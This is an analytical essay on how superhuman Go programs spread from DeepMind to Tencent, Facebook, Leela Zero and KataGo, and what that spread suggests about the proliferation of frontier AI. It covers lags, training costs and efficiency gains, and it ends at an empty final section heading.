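# Does the spread of superhuman Go predict how fast frontier AI capabilities proliferate?

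## What does it mean to say that Go predicts how AI spreads?

Go is an old board game from East Asia, and for decades no computer program could beat its best human players. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat the professional Lee Sedol four games to one in a match in Seoul. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away. DeepMind never published AlphaGo's code, but within about two years other groups had Go programs that beat top professionals, and some put theirs online for anyone to download.

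Proliferation is the spread of an AI capability from the developer that first had it to other developers and to the public. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and a handful of companies build them at great expense. Their abilities could spread as superhuman Go did. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that society's chance of limiting the harm from a dangerous capability depends on how much time passes between a large developer disclosing it and malicious or irresponsible users getting it. If Go is a good guide to how fast capabilities spread, that time is short.

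### How AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero worked

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a stone by occupying all the points next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The first move has 361 options, and a game can last 250 to 300 moves. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode of May 2026, Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who had just built his own AlphaGo-style program, estimated that there are about 361³⁰⁰ possible continuations, before allowing for duplicates. No computer can check them all. The rules also give no reward until the game ends, so a program cannot use them to tell whether its fortieth move was good.

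AlphaGo got around this with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) that a training procedure tunes on examples. Its policy network gave every legal move in a position a probability, higher for moves that looked strong, so the program could ignore most of the 361 options. Its value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, so the program could stop looking ahead after some number of moves instead of playing every line to the end.

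Monte Carlo tree search combined the two. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree of possible continuations again and again. At each step it picks the move *a* with the largest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average result of that move so far, P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, N counts the visits to the position, n(a) counts the visits to the move, and c is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have done well. The right-hand term favours moves that the program has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the visits add up. On reaching a new position the program applies its networks and passes the estimate back up the path. After a few hundred or a few thousand such walks, it plays the move it visited most.

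DeepMind first trained the original AlphaGo on games by human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (October 2017), started with only the rules and learned through self-play (games against itself). A search usually finds a better move than the network alone suggests, so training used the search's choices as the target for the network's move probabilities. The winner of each finished game was the target for the network's estimate of the chance of winning. The improved network made the next searches stronger, and the cycle repeated. AlphaGo Zero used one network instead of two, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to the Future of Life Institute's *DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero Becomes Go Champion Without Human Assistance* (2017).

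### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate text, software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights on a very large and varied collection of text so that it gives a higher probability to the token that really came next. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) cites an estimate that pretraining GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples to make it better at a particular kind of task. Developers of recent models have added reinforcement learning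 on problems with checkable answers, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. The resulting models are called reasoning models. This last stage is the most similar to AlphaGo's training, since in both a program can compute the reward.

### The inference and who has drawn it

Laid out as an argument, the claim that Go predicts the spread of AI runs like this:

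1. Superhuman Go belonged to one laboratory, outsiders matched it within a couple of years, and the cost of matching it then collapsed.
2. Developers build frontier AI by similar methods.
3. So frontier AI capabilities will spread about as fast.

Few people have put all of this in print, and Jang comes closest. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that what once took DeepMind a whole team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing, thanks to language models that write code. This is one version of the claim that a given capability gets cheaper very quickly, though his evidence is about Go alone. Jang also writes in *AutoGo*, the page that accompanies his code, that his best model "plays OK" but misjudges which groups of stones are alive and which are dead. The 3,000 hours of processor time he lists for it in his *AutoGo* slides, against 464,000 for AlphaGo Zero, therefore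 produced a weaker player.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, made an older and blunter version of this argument. AlphaGo matters, the commenter wrote, because it shows that superhuman AI "can be cobbled together in a garage from open code", and nobody can base a cartel on a product like that. The conclusion is the same as above, but the evidence is how little effort DeepMind supposedly needed to build AlphaGo, which is different from the effort needed to copy it.

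The best-known dispute over AlphaGo was about how fast a single project can improve, not how fast capabilities spread. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the program's rapid rise to argue that an AI system's abilities can increase quickly without help from a large market of specialised suppliers, though he granted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". Robin Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software*, on Overcoming Bias, that a single innovation seldom makes a big difference and that most value comes from many small ones. The dispute bears on proliferation only indirectly. Rivals may take much longer to reproduce a lead built on many small improvements than one built on a single big idea, which lasts only until the idea gets out.

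Google DeepMind (2026), looking back on the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match, called AlphaGo "a definitive preview of the AI era". This is the company's view of its own work, and it concerns what AI would become able to do. The methods are similar in that AlphaGo and language models are both neural networks that learn partly from automatic rewards. But Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Jang, pointed out a difference. AlphaGo's tree search supplies a better move to learn from at every turn, whereas simple reinforcement learning on a language model gets one score for an answer that may run to more than 100,000 tokens, and has to work out which tokens deserve the credit.

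The argument has a larger gap between its second and third lines. Even if the methods were identical, the conclusion would follow only if method alone determined the speed of spread, and cost and how much the leader discloses clearly affect it too. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that DeepMind released neither code nor weights for AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, but gave enough detail for outsiders to build a similar system with a few assumptions of their own. A laboratory that used the same techniques but kept them secret would have been harder to copy.

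### Three things that "spread" can mean

When people say a capability has spread, they may mean that another firm can build the system, that an individual can build it, or that anyone can run a copy. These can happen years apart and in any order.

Facebook's Go program made it much easier to run a superhuman system, but hardly easier for an individual to build one. Tian and Zitnick (2018) explain in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* that the company set out early in 2018 to reproduce AlphaGo Zero's results. Its success showed that a second large firm could build a superhuman Go program. On 2 May, Facebook released the trained model and the code, so anyone could run one. Individuals were hardly closer to building their own, because they still lacked the computing power used to train it. Volunteers had got around that by pooling their machines, and some of their projects were already under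 way, but a group sharing hardware is a different case from one person with a budget. Whether a lone individual can now match AlphaGo Zero from scratch depends on how serious one considers the flaws in Jang's program.

Cottier defines diffusion as an actor acquiring an existing artifact, such as a trained model, a dataset or an algorithm, and counts training a replica as one way of acquiring it. He distinguishes this from multiple discovery, where two groups reach the same result independently, usually from the same earlier work. The distinction matters for any claim about cause because, if a second laboratory would have reached the result anyway, the leader's publications did not speed it up, and a lag of eighteen months is weak evidence of how fast knowledge travels.

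Whether anyone can run a copy of a language model depends on how it is released and what hardware it needs. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can cut customers off. A company that publishes the weights cannot take them back, which is why Pilz and colleagues call the step irreversible. Even then, the hardware may be a barrier. Cottier calculates that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes, while the best machine-learning processor he knew of in 2022 held 80, so someone with the weights would have needed at least five. A Go network is tiny by comparison. Jang says that one with perhaps three million parameters will beat most human players without any search.

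The right meaning depends on why someone is asking. Someone asking whether a company will keep its market wants to know about rival firms, while someone worried about misuse wants to know who can run a copy, much more than who could have trained it.

### A fixed level and a moving frontier

There are also two ways to measure how far behind a follower is. The lag is the time between the leader first demonstrating a fixed level of ability and the follower reaching it. The gap is the difference between their best abilities on a given day. To see how the two measures can give different results, suppose that ability has a score and that the leader doubles its score every year.

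| Level | Leader reaches it | Follower reaches it | Lag | Leader's level that day | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | month 0 | month 18 | 18 months | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | month 12 | month 27 | 15 months | 40 | 20 |
| 40 | month 24 | month 36 | 12 months | 80 | 40 |

The lag fell from eighteen months at the lowest level to twelve at the highest, while the gap quadrupled, so the follower is catching up by the first measure and falling behind by the second. If the leader had stopped at level 10, the lag would still be eighteen months, but the gap would be zero once the follower reached that level.

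Pilz and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which performance is a function of the money a developer spends on computing, p = f(i). The function rises over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient. This has two effects. The access effect is that the spending needed for any fixed performance falls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same spending buys more performance, for the leader as well as everyone else. In the conference version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) follow an imaginary "Capability X" as it reaches large investors, then firms with moderate budgets, then individuals and small research groups, while the large investors move on to something better. In the model, everyone's spending stays constant and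 everyone gets the efficiency gains at once. Neither is quite true, and Pilz and colleagues note that leaders have raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap.

The exception is when performance reaches a ceiling, beyond which more ability adds little of use. The leader's advantage then stops growing and smaller developers narrow the gap. Go has something like a ceiling a little above the best humans for someone who wants a sparring partner or a teacher, but not for someone who wants to win a tournament between programs, where a small edge can win the whole prize. After beating the best humans, DeepMind turned to scientific problems, and the leader's score barely changed while other developers caught up.

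The Go record mostly shows how long other programs took to reach one fixed level, beating the best humans, and that lag depends on the start and end dates chosen. Most accounts start with AlphaGo's Seoul match in March 2016, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* takes 2017 as a reasonable date for play at the top human level. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player that May, and in October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) counts a year and a half from AlphaGo to open-source programs such as Leela Zero, in late 2017. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) instead identifies Facebook's program as the first convincingly superhuman open-source one, citing its 20–0 record against top professionals. Counting to the release of Facebook's program, the lag is 26 months from the Seoul match and about twelve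 from the May 2017 match.

### What a single case can support

One case can refute a universal claim. Go shows that a superhuman AI system doesn't have to stay with its maker for a decade, and that outsiders don't always need the original code to match it.

Go's spread is much weaker as a forecast. Suppose that each new superhuman capability has the same unknown probability of spreading within two years, and that a forecaster starts with no idea what that probability is. After one fast case, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one spreads within two years at two-thirds, up from one-half. But the forecaster's 90% range for the underlying probability still runs from 22% to 97%. The calculation also assumes that Go and frontier models belong to the same class, which is the point in dispute. And it ignores that people remember Go because a famous private achievement became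 public so quickly, whereas a capability that spread slowly would be less memorable.

A historical case is more useful for forecasting when we know why it turned out that way. If superhuman Go spread fast because the method was public, the training data could be generated with computation alone and the goal was unambiguous, then a forecaster can check whether those causes are present for a language model, and expect a different speed where they are missing. Cottier studied nine GPT-3-like models, which are much more similar to today's systems than AlphaGo is, and still called the connection between narrow historical cases and the largest questions about AI "highly uncertain".

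## How did superhuman Go reach other developers and the public?

Companies built superhuman Go programs first and kept them private. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had a program that was beating top professionals by early 2017, about a year after the Seoul match. The public got such programs only after DeepMind published its AlphaGo Zero paper in October 2017. A group of volunteers, Facebook, and a programmer at a trading firm then used the paper to build programs, which they released for free.

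| Date | Event | Who built it, and with what | What outsiders could do | Months after Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | DeepMind | Read a paper on the method | 0 |
| March 2017 | Fine Art wins a computer Go cup | Tencent, 13 people, about a year | Nothing new, but a second firm had a strong program | 12 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie 3–0 | DeepMind | Nothing new | 14 |
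| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero paper | DeepMind | Read a method that needs no human games | 19 |
| October 2017 | Leela Zero starts | Gian-Carlo Pascutto and volunteers' home computers | Join in, and run each new version | 19 |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero paper | DeepMind, over 5,000 of Google's own chips | Read a simpler method | 21 |
| May 2018 | ELF OpenGo release | Facebook, 2,000 GPUs for the later, retrained version | Run a superhuman program | 26 |
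| February 2019 | First KataGo release | David Wu at Jane Street; under 30 GPUs for the training run he later described | Run it, and train a weaker one at home | 35 |

### Tencent copies the first AlphaGo

DeepMind described the original AlphaGo in *Nature* on 27 January 2016, six weeks before the Seoul match. The next day a Tencent vice-president messaged Liu Yongsheng, an engineering manager, to ask whether he felt confident about building a Go program. Liu told Synced (2017) that he had to read about the subject first. By 4 March he had a demonstration that played at the level of a middling amateur. The program, Fine Art, beat its first professional in August. In November it split two games with Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, and won five of six against Park Junghwan, the best in Korea. From mid-February 2017 it won about 90% of its games against national and world champions.

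Like AlphaGo, Fine Art combined two neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. Tencent trained it on databases of human games and on self-play. Liu said the design more or less followed the *Nature* paper, with some improvements by his team. In March 2017, Fine Art won the UEC Cup, a Tokyo tournament for Go programs. TechNode (2017) reported that the organisers had invited AlphaGo, but DeepMind declined.

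The evidence that Fine Art was superhuman is good but informal. China Daily (2017) counted 388 wins in 509 games against well-known players up to 9 March, including 16 of 21 against Ke Jie. Synced gives 406 wins in 534. Both win rates are 76%, and both include months when the program was still weak. But the games were played online on Tencent's own site, and neither outlet gives the time limits. Tencent also had not caught up with DeepMind. AlphaGo had won 60 games in a row by 5 January 2017, while Fine Art was still losing about one in ten games to champions that spring.

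Fine Art therefore counts as spread in only one sense, because another firm, Tencent, had built a strong program but nobody outside the company could run a copy. *ELF OpenGo* lists four more proprietary programs: Golaxy, DeepZen, Dolbaram and Baduki. Golaxy, from a Chinese research group, won 40 of 41 games against top players in May 2018.

This record conflicts with *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, which says that attempts to replicate AlphaGo "really went nowhere" until AlphaGo Zero appeared. The paper's explanation is that the original AlphaGo needed hundreds of thousands of expert games, which outsiders struggled to get. That may well have held back hobbyists and universities, but it did not hold back a company that had game databases, one of China's busiest Go sites, and professionals willing to play on it.

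### What DeepMind published and what it kept

DeepMind released neither code nor weights for any version of AlphaGo. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced the new program on 18 October. Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that outside researchers could probably replicate parts of the system from the paper, according to press reports collected in the forum thread *AlphaGo second paper released* (2017).

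He was right, partly because followers could work out the missing details by experiment. *ELF OpenGo* lists what DeepMind's papers left unclear, including the constant *c* in the search formula. Facebook's researchers tried three values in shortened training runs and settled on 1.5. KataGo later used 1.1 and also became superhuman, so followers did not need DeepMind's exact number. Facebook also had to guess at a setting that stops parallel searches from crowding onto the same move. None of the values it tried did better than the default of 1.

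DeepMind also made replication easier with a second paper. AlphaGo Zero had let a new network generate training games only after it beat the previous best in 55% of test games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which dropped that step and kept updating one network. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Facebook trained a small network with each procedure for 12 hours, and the AlphaZero one won all 100 games. DeepMind's paper also listed the hardware, including 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) just to play the training games, so other developers knew how much computing one successful run had used.

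Superhuman Go spread through papers, game records and reimplementation. Fine Art used records of human games. Programs that followed AlphaGo Zero used records of games they had played against themselves, and Leela Zero and Facebook both made theirs public.

### Leela Zero

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer who had already written a Go program called Leela, put Leela Zero online a week after the AlphaGo Zero paper. According to the project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *leela-zero*, it was "a fairly faithful reimplementation" of AlphaGo Zero. It lacked trained weights, though, and the description's estimate for recomputing AlphaGo Zero's was about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. The project asked for help, and volunteers ran a small program that played games on their own computers and uploaded the results to a central server for training.

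Pascutto had working code within days, but the program played weakly. In mid-November one person who tried it wrote in the forum thread *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released* (2017) that it "plays like crazily random". *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* counts a year and a half from AlphaGo to open-source programs, but that count ends in late 2017, when Leela Zero had started but was not yet superhuman.

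No formal match establishes the later date. By late April 2018 Leela Zero was the strongest open-source program, and a Go player in the thread *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights* gave figures that put it roughly level with the best humans when run on very good hardware. This is one poster's estimate, and it compares programs with people who had seldom played them. Leela Zero kept improving for at least another year, in part by training on Facebook's games. In *Mobile Networks for Computer Go*, Cazenave (2020) used Leela Zero games from number 19,000,000 onwards and judged its latest versions stronger than Facebook's program.

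Leela Zero let anyone run a copy, and it showed that a crowd could build one.

### ELF OpenGo

Facebook has the best evidence of any follower. Its earlier program, Darkforest, had been runner-up in the 2016 UEC Cup and supplied the game engine for its new program. By April 2018, Facebook had a prototype to test against professionals.

The four players were Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, who ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. Each played five games. The program ran on a single GPU and took 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 walks down its search tree. It did no thinking during its opponents' turns. The humans had no time limit. Most games lasted three to four hours, and the longest more than six. Facebook paid the players and offered them significantly more for a win. The prototype won all 20 games. (The announcement on 2 May reported 14 wins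 and no losses.)

Twenty wins in a row are strong evidence despite the small sample. A program with a constant chance of winning below 86% would win twenty straight games less than one time in twenty. The conditions favoured the humans, except that the five-game limit gave them little time to find a weakness. Neither of the world's top two players took part, but the players ranked 3rd and 5th did no better than the one ranked 30th.

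Facebook also tested the prototype against the 25 April 2018 version of Leela Zero, with 50 seconds a move for each program. Tian and Zitnick first announced a score of 200–0. Leela Zero's developers pointed out that a fault in the set-up had given their program less time than intended, and a rerun ended 198–2. A longer series finished 980–18, a win rate of 98.2%. That is a gap of about 700 points on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected score. Facebook's program was therefore far ahead of the best open alternative, but the evidence that it was superhuman comes from the 20 games against professionals.

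The model that Facebook released on 2 May was this prototype. Anyone with a good graphics card could run it, but nobody could have retrained it, because Facebook's researchers had changed the code while it was training. They therefore trained a new model from scratch, on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019) announced the new model in February 2019. The new model won 60% of its games against the prototype, and this time Facebook also published the 20 million training games.

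### KataGo

Twelve days after that announcement, David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, released KataGo. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes a 19-day training run on fewer than 30 GPUs provided by his employer. Wu then tested KataGo against Facebook's retrained model in three 400-game matches, under different time and search limits, and KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games in each. The code and the trained networks are free to download.

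KataGo is the closest example of an individual building a superhuman program, but Wu's employer lent him the GPUs for three weeks, and few individuals have access to that many for that long. Wu also reports that several people used his code to train a program from scratch on a single GPU within days, but those programs only reached strong amateur level. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the older program Crazy Stone, may have done better. Cazenave says Coulom's Crazy Zero reached superhuman play on "limited hardware", but doesn't say how much hardware or when.

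### Two years or six months?

Facebook's release on 2 May 2018 came about 26 months after the Seoul match and six and a half months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. Judged by this release, superhuman Go took about two years or about six months to spread, depending on which of those events is the starting point.

The figures differ because one is counted from the Seoul match and the other from the AlphaGo Zero paper. The match showed that a program could beat one of the best human players, and the paper explained how to train such a program with no human games. The count from Seoul includes the 19 months before anyone outside DeepMind could have copied AlphaGo Zero. Without those months, the count measures how fast a capable group can follow published instructions.

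But publication alone does not explain the difference, because the original AlphaGo's method was also published. Tencent won its cup about 14 months after that paper, and two years after it no open-source program had convincingly beaten top professionals. Facebook's open-source program did so within half a year of the AlphaGo Zero paper. The later method did not need expert games, and developers had also had two more years to build up skills and software.

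Lags are measured from the leader's demonstration, not its paper. A rival firm's program beat the best humans about a year after the leader's did, if Fine Art's online results count. A program that anyone could download did so after 26 months.

The six-month figure is not a lag in this sense. AlphaGo Zero was much stronger than the program that played in Seoul, and nobody could check whether Facebook's prototype matched AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind had released nothing to play against. Facebook's researchers claim only that their retrained model was "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size. If they are right, the lag at AlphaGo Zero's level was about 16 months, from October 2017 to February 2019.

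All these counts start from a public event, but DeepMind had its results earlier. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015, and DeepMind kept the match quiet until January 2016. *Nature* received the AlphaGo Zero manuscript on 7 April 2017, according to the citation in *AlphaGo second paper released*. Facebook's release came almost 13 months later, and about half of that time passed before the paper was published.

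If a company demonstrates a system but never explains how it trained it, the demonstration is the only available starting point for measuring how long the system takes to spread. For Go, that time was 26 months, which may be too short an estimate for such a system because DeepMind published its method along the way.

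## What did it cost to match AlphaGo Zero, and why did the cost fall?

Repeating one of DeepMind's two AlphaGo Zero training runs on rented chips in early 2018 would have cost between $3 million and $35 million, depending on the run. In June 2019 David Wu trained KataGo to a slightly higher strength than Facebook's replica with about a fiftieth of the computation. Both used the same model of GPU, so the saving did not come from faster chips. Training a much stronger program remained expensive, and Eric Jang's much cheaper 2026 rebuild relied on KataGo's networks.

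### Renting the chips

DeepMind did not publish what AlphaGo Zero cost, but Dan Huang's *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) estimates it from DeepMind's paper. The estimate covers only the self-play games, because the 64 GPUs and 19 CPUs that updated the network cost little compared with the TPUs (Google's own chips) that played the games.

DeepMind had reported that the three-day run produced 4.9 million games, that a move took about 0.4 seconds, and that each machine held four TPUs. Huang assumed 211 moves per game and used Google's rental price in March 2018, $6.50 per TPU per hour. The calculation runs as follows:

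1. 4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds = 413.6 million seconds, or about 114,900 machine-hours.
2. 114,900 machine-hours × 4 TPUs = about 459,500 TPU-hours.
3. 459,500 TPU-hours × $6.50 = about $2.99 million.

DeepMind's paper left out the number of machines. Finishing the games in 72 hours would have taken about 1,595 of them, or 6,380 TPUs.

DeepMind also trained a second, larger network for about 40 days. It had twice as many layers, so Huang doubled the time per move.

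| | Three-day run | Forty-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Seconds per move | 0.4 (reported) | 0.8 (Huang's assumption) |
| TPU-hours | about 459,500 | about 5.44 million |
| Cost at $6.50 per TPU-hour | $2,986,822 | $35,354,222 |

The forty-day run cost twelve times as much as the three-day run because it had six times as many games and each move took twice as long. Huang's figure of about $35 million for the paper's experiments covers only the forty-day run. Adding the three-day run brings the total to about $38 million.

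The $35 million figure is far too high for judging how fast superhuman Go could spread. Huang notes that AlphaGo Zero passed the version that beat Lee Sedol after only 36 hours of training. That is half of the three-day run, so matching that version would have cost about $1.5 million if the machines worked at a steady rate.

Huang's method has errors in both directions. The rental price probably includes a sizable profit for Google, so DeepMind's own cost was probably lower. But he left out salaries and priced only one successful attempt at each run, while a team still working out the method also pays for failed attempts.

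### The same games on a home computer

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who started Leela Zero, did a similar calculation two days after DeepMind published its paper, and posted it to a mailing list for Go programmers in the thread *Zero performance* (Pascutto, 2017). He rebuilt the larger network and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a fast gaming card. One move took 9.3 seconds, against the 0.4 seconds DeepMind had reported. At 200 moves a game, one card would need about 1,700 years to play 29 million games. Ten volunteers would need 170 years, and 80 volunteers, the most he hoped for, about 20. He hoped someone would tell him he had missed a factor of 100 or more.

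Two shortcuts proposed in the replies cut the estimate by a factor of 32, to about 53 years for one card. One programmer suggested using half as many layers, each half as wide, which cuts the work per position about eightfold. Pascutto added that 400 playouts (walks down the search tree) per move might be enough instead of 1,600, which cuts the work by another factor of four. He thought ten people could then get some results within a few months, though he wondered how much weaker the shortcuts would make the program.

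He also pointed out that games played by a small network could later train a bigger one, so starting small would waste no effort. Leela Zero and KataGo both grew their networks this way.

### From 74 GPU-years to 1.4

Wu gives the total computation behind three runs that each ended with a superhuman program.

| Program | Chips | Training time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | about 3 days | about 41 TPU-years |
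| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13–14 days | about 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | about 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days | about 1.4 GPU-years |

A GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year, and a TPU-year is one of Google's chips running for a year. The two kinds of chip work at different speeds, so only the two GPU rows are directly comparable, and the figures do not show that Facebook needed almost twice as much computation as DeepMind. Huang's forty-day run took about 620 TPU-years, while the same games would have taken 1,700 years on Pascutto's card. On those estimates, one TPU did the work of almost three of his cards.

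GPUs also differ in speed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of programs trained to beat KataGo, timed several GPU models on generating games. The fastest, an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, was about 3.2 times as fast as the V100s that Facebook and Wu used.

Wu therefore made a second comparison that ignored hardware, counting how often each program ran its neural network during self-play and weighting each use by the network's size. KataGo was again about 50 times more efficient than Facebook's program, and at least ten times more efficient than Leela Zero. The Leela Zero figure is rough because some of its data had been lost, bugs had slowed the first 10–15% of its training, and Wu did not try to count the computation behind the games it had borrowed from Facebook's networks.

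In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, Jang puts KataGo's compute saving over AlphaGo Zero at 40-fold. His total of 464,000 hours for AlphaGo Zero matches Huang's TPU-hours for the three-day run plus 72 hours on each of the 64 GPUs, so it mixes TPU-hours with GPU-hours.

AlphaZero's 41 TPU-years would have cost about $2.3 million at the price Huang used. At an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour for a V100, KataGo's run would cost about $37,000.

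### How KataGo saved computation

AlphaZero's method learns from who won each game and which moves the search rated best. Most of Wu's changes make the program learn more from the same amount of search.

The first change dealt with a conflict between these two kinds of learning. Each game gives only one result to learn from, so estimates of the chance of winning improve fastest when the program plays many quick games. Learning move probabilities requires long searches, because a short search seldom departs from the network's first guess. AlphaZero used 800 playouts for every move. For most of its run, KataGo used 1,000 playouts on a random quarter of its moves and 200 on the rest, and it trained only on the positions that got the full search. This averages 400 playouts per move, so the same computation produces 2.5 times as many games as using 1,000 on every move, and still yields 62.5% as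 many full searches for training.

Wu also changed how the program explores. Self-play programs add random noise to their move probabilities so that they sometimes try moves the network dislikes. A good move can look bad on its first evaluation, and the search then drops it. KataGo guarantees every move that the search has tried at least

√(2 · P · N)

playouts, where P is the move's probability after the noise and N is the number of playouts so far. In a search of 1,000 playouts, a move with a probability of 2% gets six or seven. Most of these moves really are bad, however, and the network learns by copying the search's visit counts. KataGo therefore subtracts the forced visits before training, unless the search found that the move deserved them. AlphaZero had no such step, so its network partly learned to imitate its own random exploration.

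The third change was global pooling. AlphaZero's network processes the board in small patches, so information takes many layers to cross it. A few of KataGo's layers compute the average and maximum of the network's internal signals over the whole board and feed the results back to every point. This is useful because distant parts of a Go board affect each other. For example, the ko rule can stop a player from recapturing a stone immediately, so a fight in one corner can depend on what threats are available in another.

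KataGo's network also predicts the opponent's next move. The program never uses this prediction when it plays, but training gets an extra signal from every position with almost no extra computation. Facebook had used the same idea in its earlier program, Darkforest.

Another addition was training the network to predict who will own each point at the end of the game and by how much the winner will win. Suppose a program loses because it misjudged one corner. The result alone doesn't show which part of the board caused the loss, but the network's ownership predictions will be wrong mostly in that corner, so training corrects them there.

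Finally, Wu gave the network some facts about Go that AlphaZero had to learn, such as how many empty points are next to a group of stones and whether a ladder, a long forced sequence of captures, will succeed. He also added two shortcuts that end finished games sooner.

To measure what each change contributed, Wu ran ablations, which are training runs with one component removed, for about two days each. He then calculated how much longer training took to reach the same strength without that component.

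| Component removed | Elo points lost | Training time needed, relative to the full program | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the search effort | 87 | 1.37 | General |
| Forced playouts and pruning | 53 | 1.25 | General |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 | General |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 | General |
| Predicting territory and score | 190 | 1.65 | Specific to Go |
| Go features and endgame shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 | Specific to Go |

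The four general changes multiply to a factor of about 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones to about 2.6, for a total of 9.1. On a logarithmic scale, the general methods therefore account for somewhat more than half of the measured gain. Wu's classification is a little loose, because he counts predicting territory as Go-specific but regards it as an example of a rule that would help elsewhere, that a network should learn to predict the parts of any outcome that is made up of parts.

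Multiplying the factors assumes that the gains don't overlap, which Wu did not test. He suspects that 9.1 is too low, because the gains from several of the changes were still growing when the two-day runs ended. A factor of 9.1 leaves a more than fivefold difference from Facebook's program. Wu attributes some of it to infrastructure and implementation, but could not check this without thousands of GPUs.

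The difference in cost may also reflect the size of the two runs. KataGo played 4.2 million games at about 400 playouts a move, and Facebook's program played 20 million at 1,600, about a 19-fold difference in games multiplied by playouts per move. KataGo also began with a network that took about 1/24 as much compute to run as its final one, by Wu's formula, and moved to larger networks as training went on. None of the ablations measured how much compute this saved.

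### Going further stayed expensive

According to Wu's records, his network reached what he roughly labels strong professional level in less than two days of the 19-day run, and superhuman level after seven and a half. He used 19 or 20 GPUs at first and up to 28 later, so the professional level took about 35 GPU-days and the superhuman level about 190. The whole run took about 510.

Each new run then took less time to reach a given strength. Wu's first run, in early 2019, lasted a week. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that the 19-day run in June surpassed its strength in just over three days, on slightly less hardware, thanks to major bug fixes and minor optimisations. The third main run, from December 2019 to June 2020, took 12 to 14 days to surpass the June run, according to KataGo's published project history.

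That third run lasted about five months and finished more than 700 Elo points above the June program, enough to beat it in about 98 games out of 100. The last 700 points took roughly ten times as long as everything before them, even though Wu was using better methods than in June.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates that training the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating in 2022 took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days, or about 43 GPU-years. That is 31 times as much computing as the 2019 run took, and more than half of what Facebook had used. The network trained on 56.6 million games, compared with 4.2 million in 2019. Volunteers supplied much of the computing for the later games. The KataGo training site lists 1,092 people who have uploaded games, though only 43 of them uploaded any in the week before that count.

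A single DeepMind paper shows the same pattern. Pascutto noted that the network trained for forty days reached an Elo rating of 5,180, while the one trained for three days reached around 4,300. DeepMind therefore used about twelve times as much computation to gain some 880 points over a program that already beat every human.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of play fell while the cost of matching the best program rose. Someone with Wu's 2019 budget could have built a superhuman program in 2022, probably a better one than in 2019, but not one that could compete with the best KataGo network. The rising cost made little difference to ordinary players, who could download the best network for free. It matters much more when the leading developer of a capability keeps the weights private, because followers must then pay to build their own.

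### Jang's rebuild in 2026

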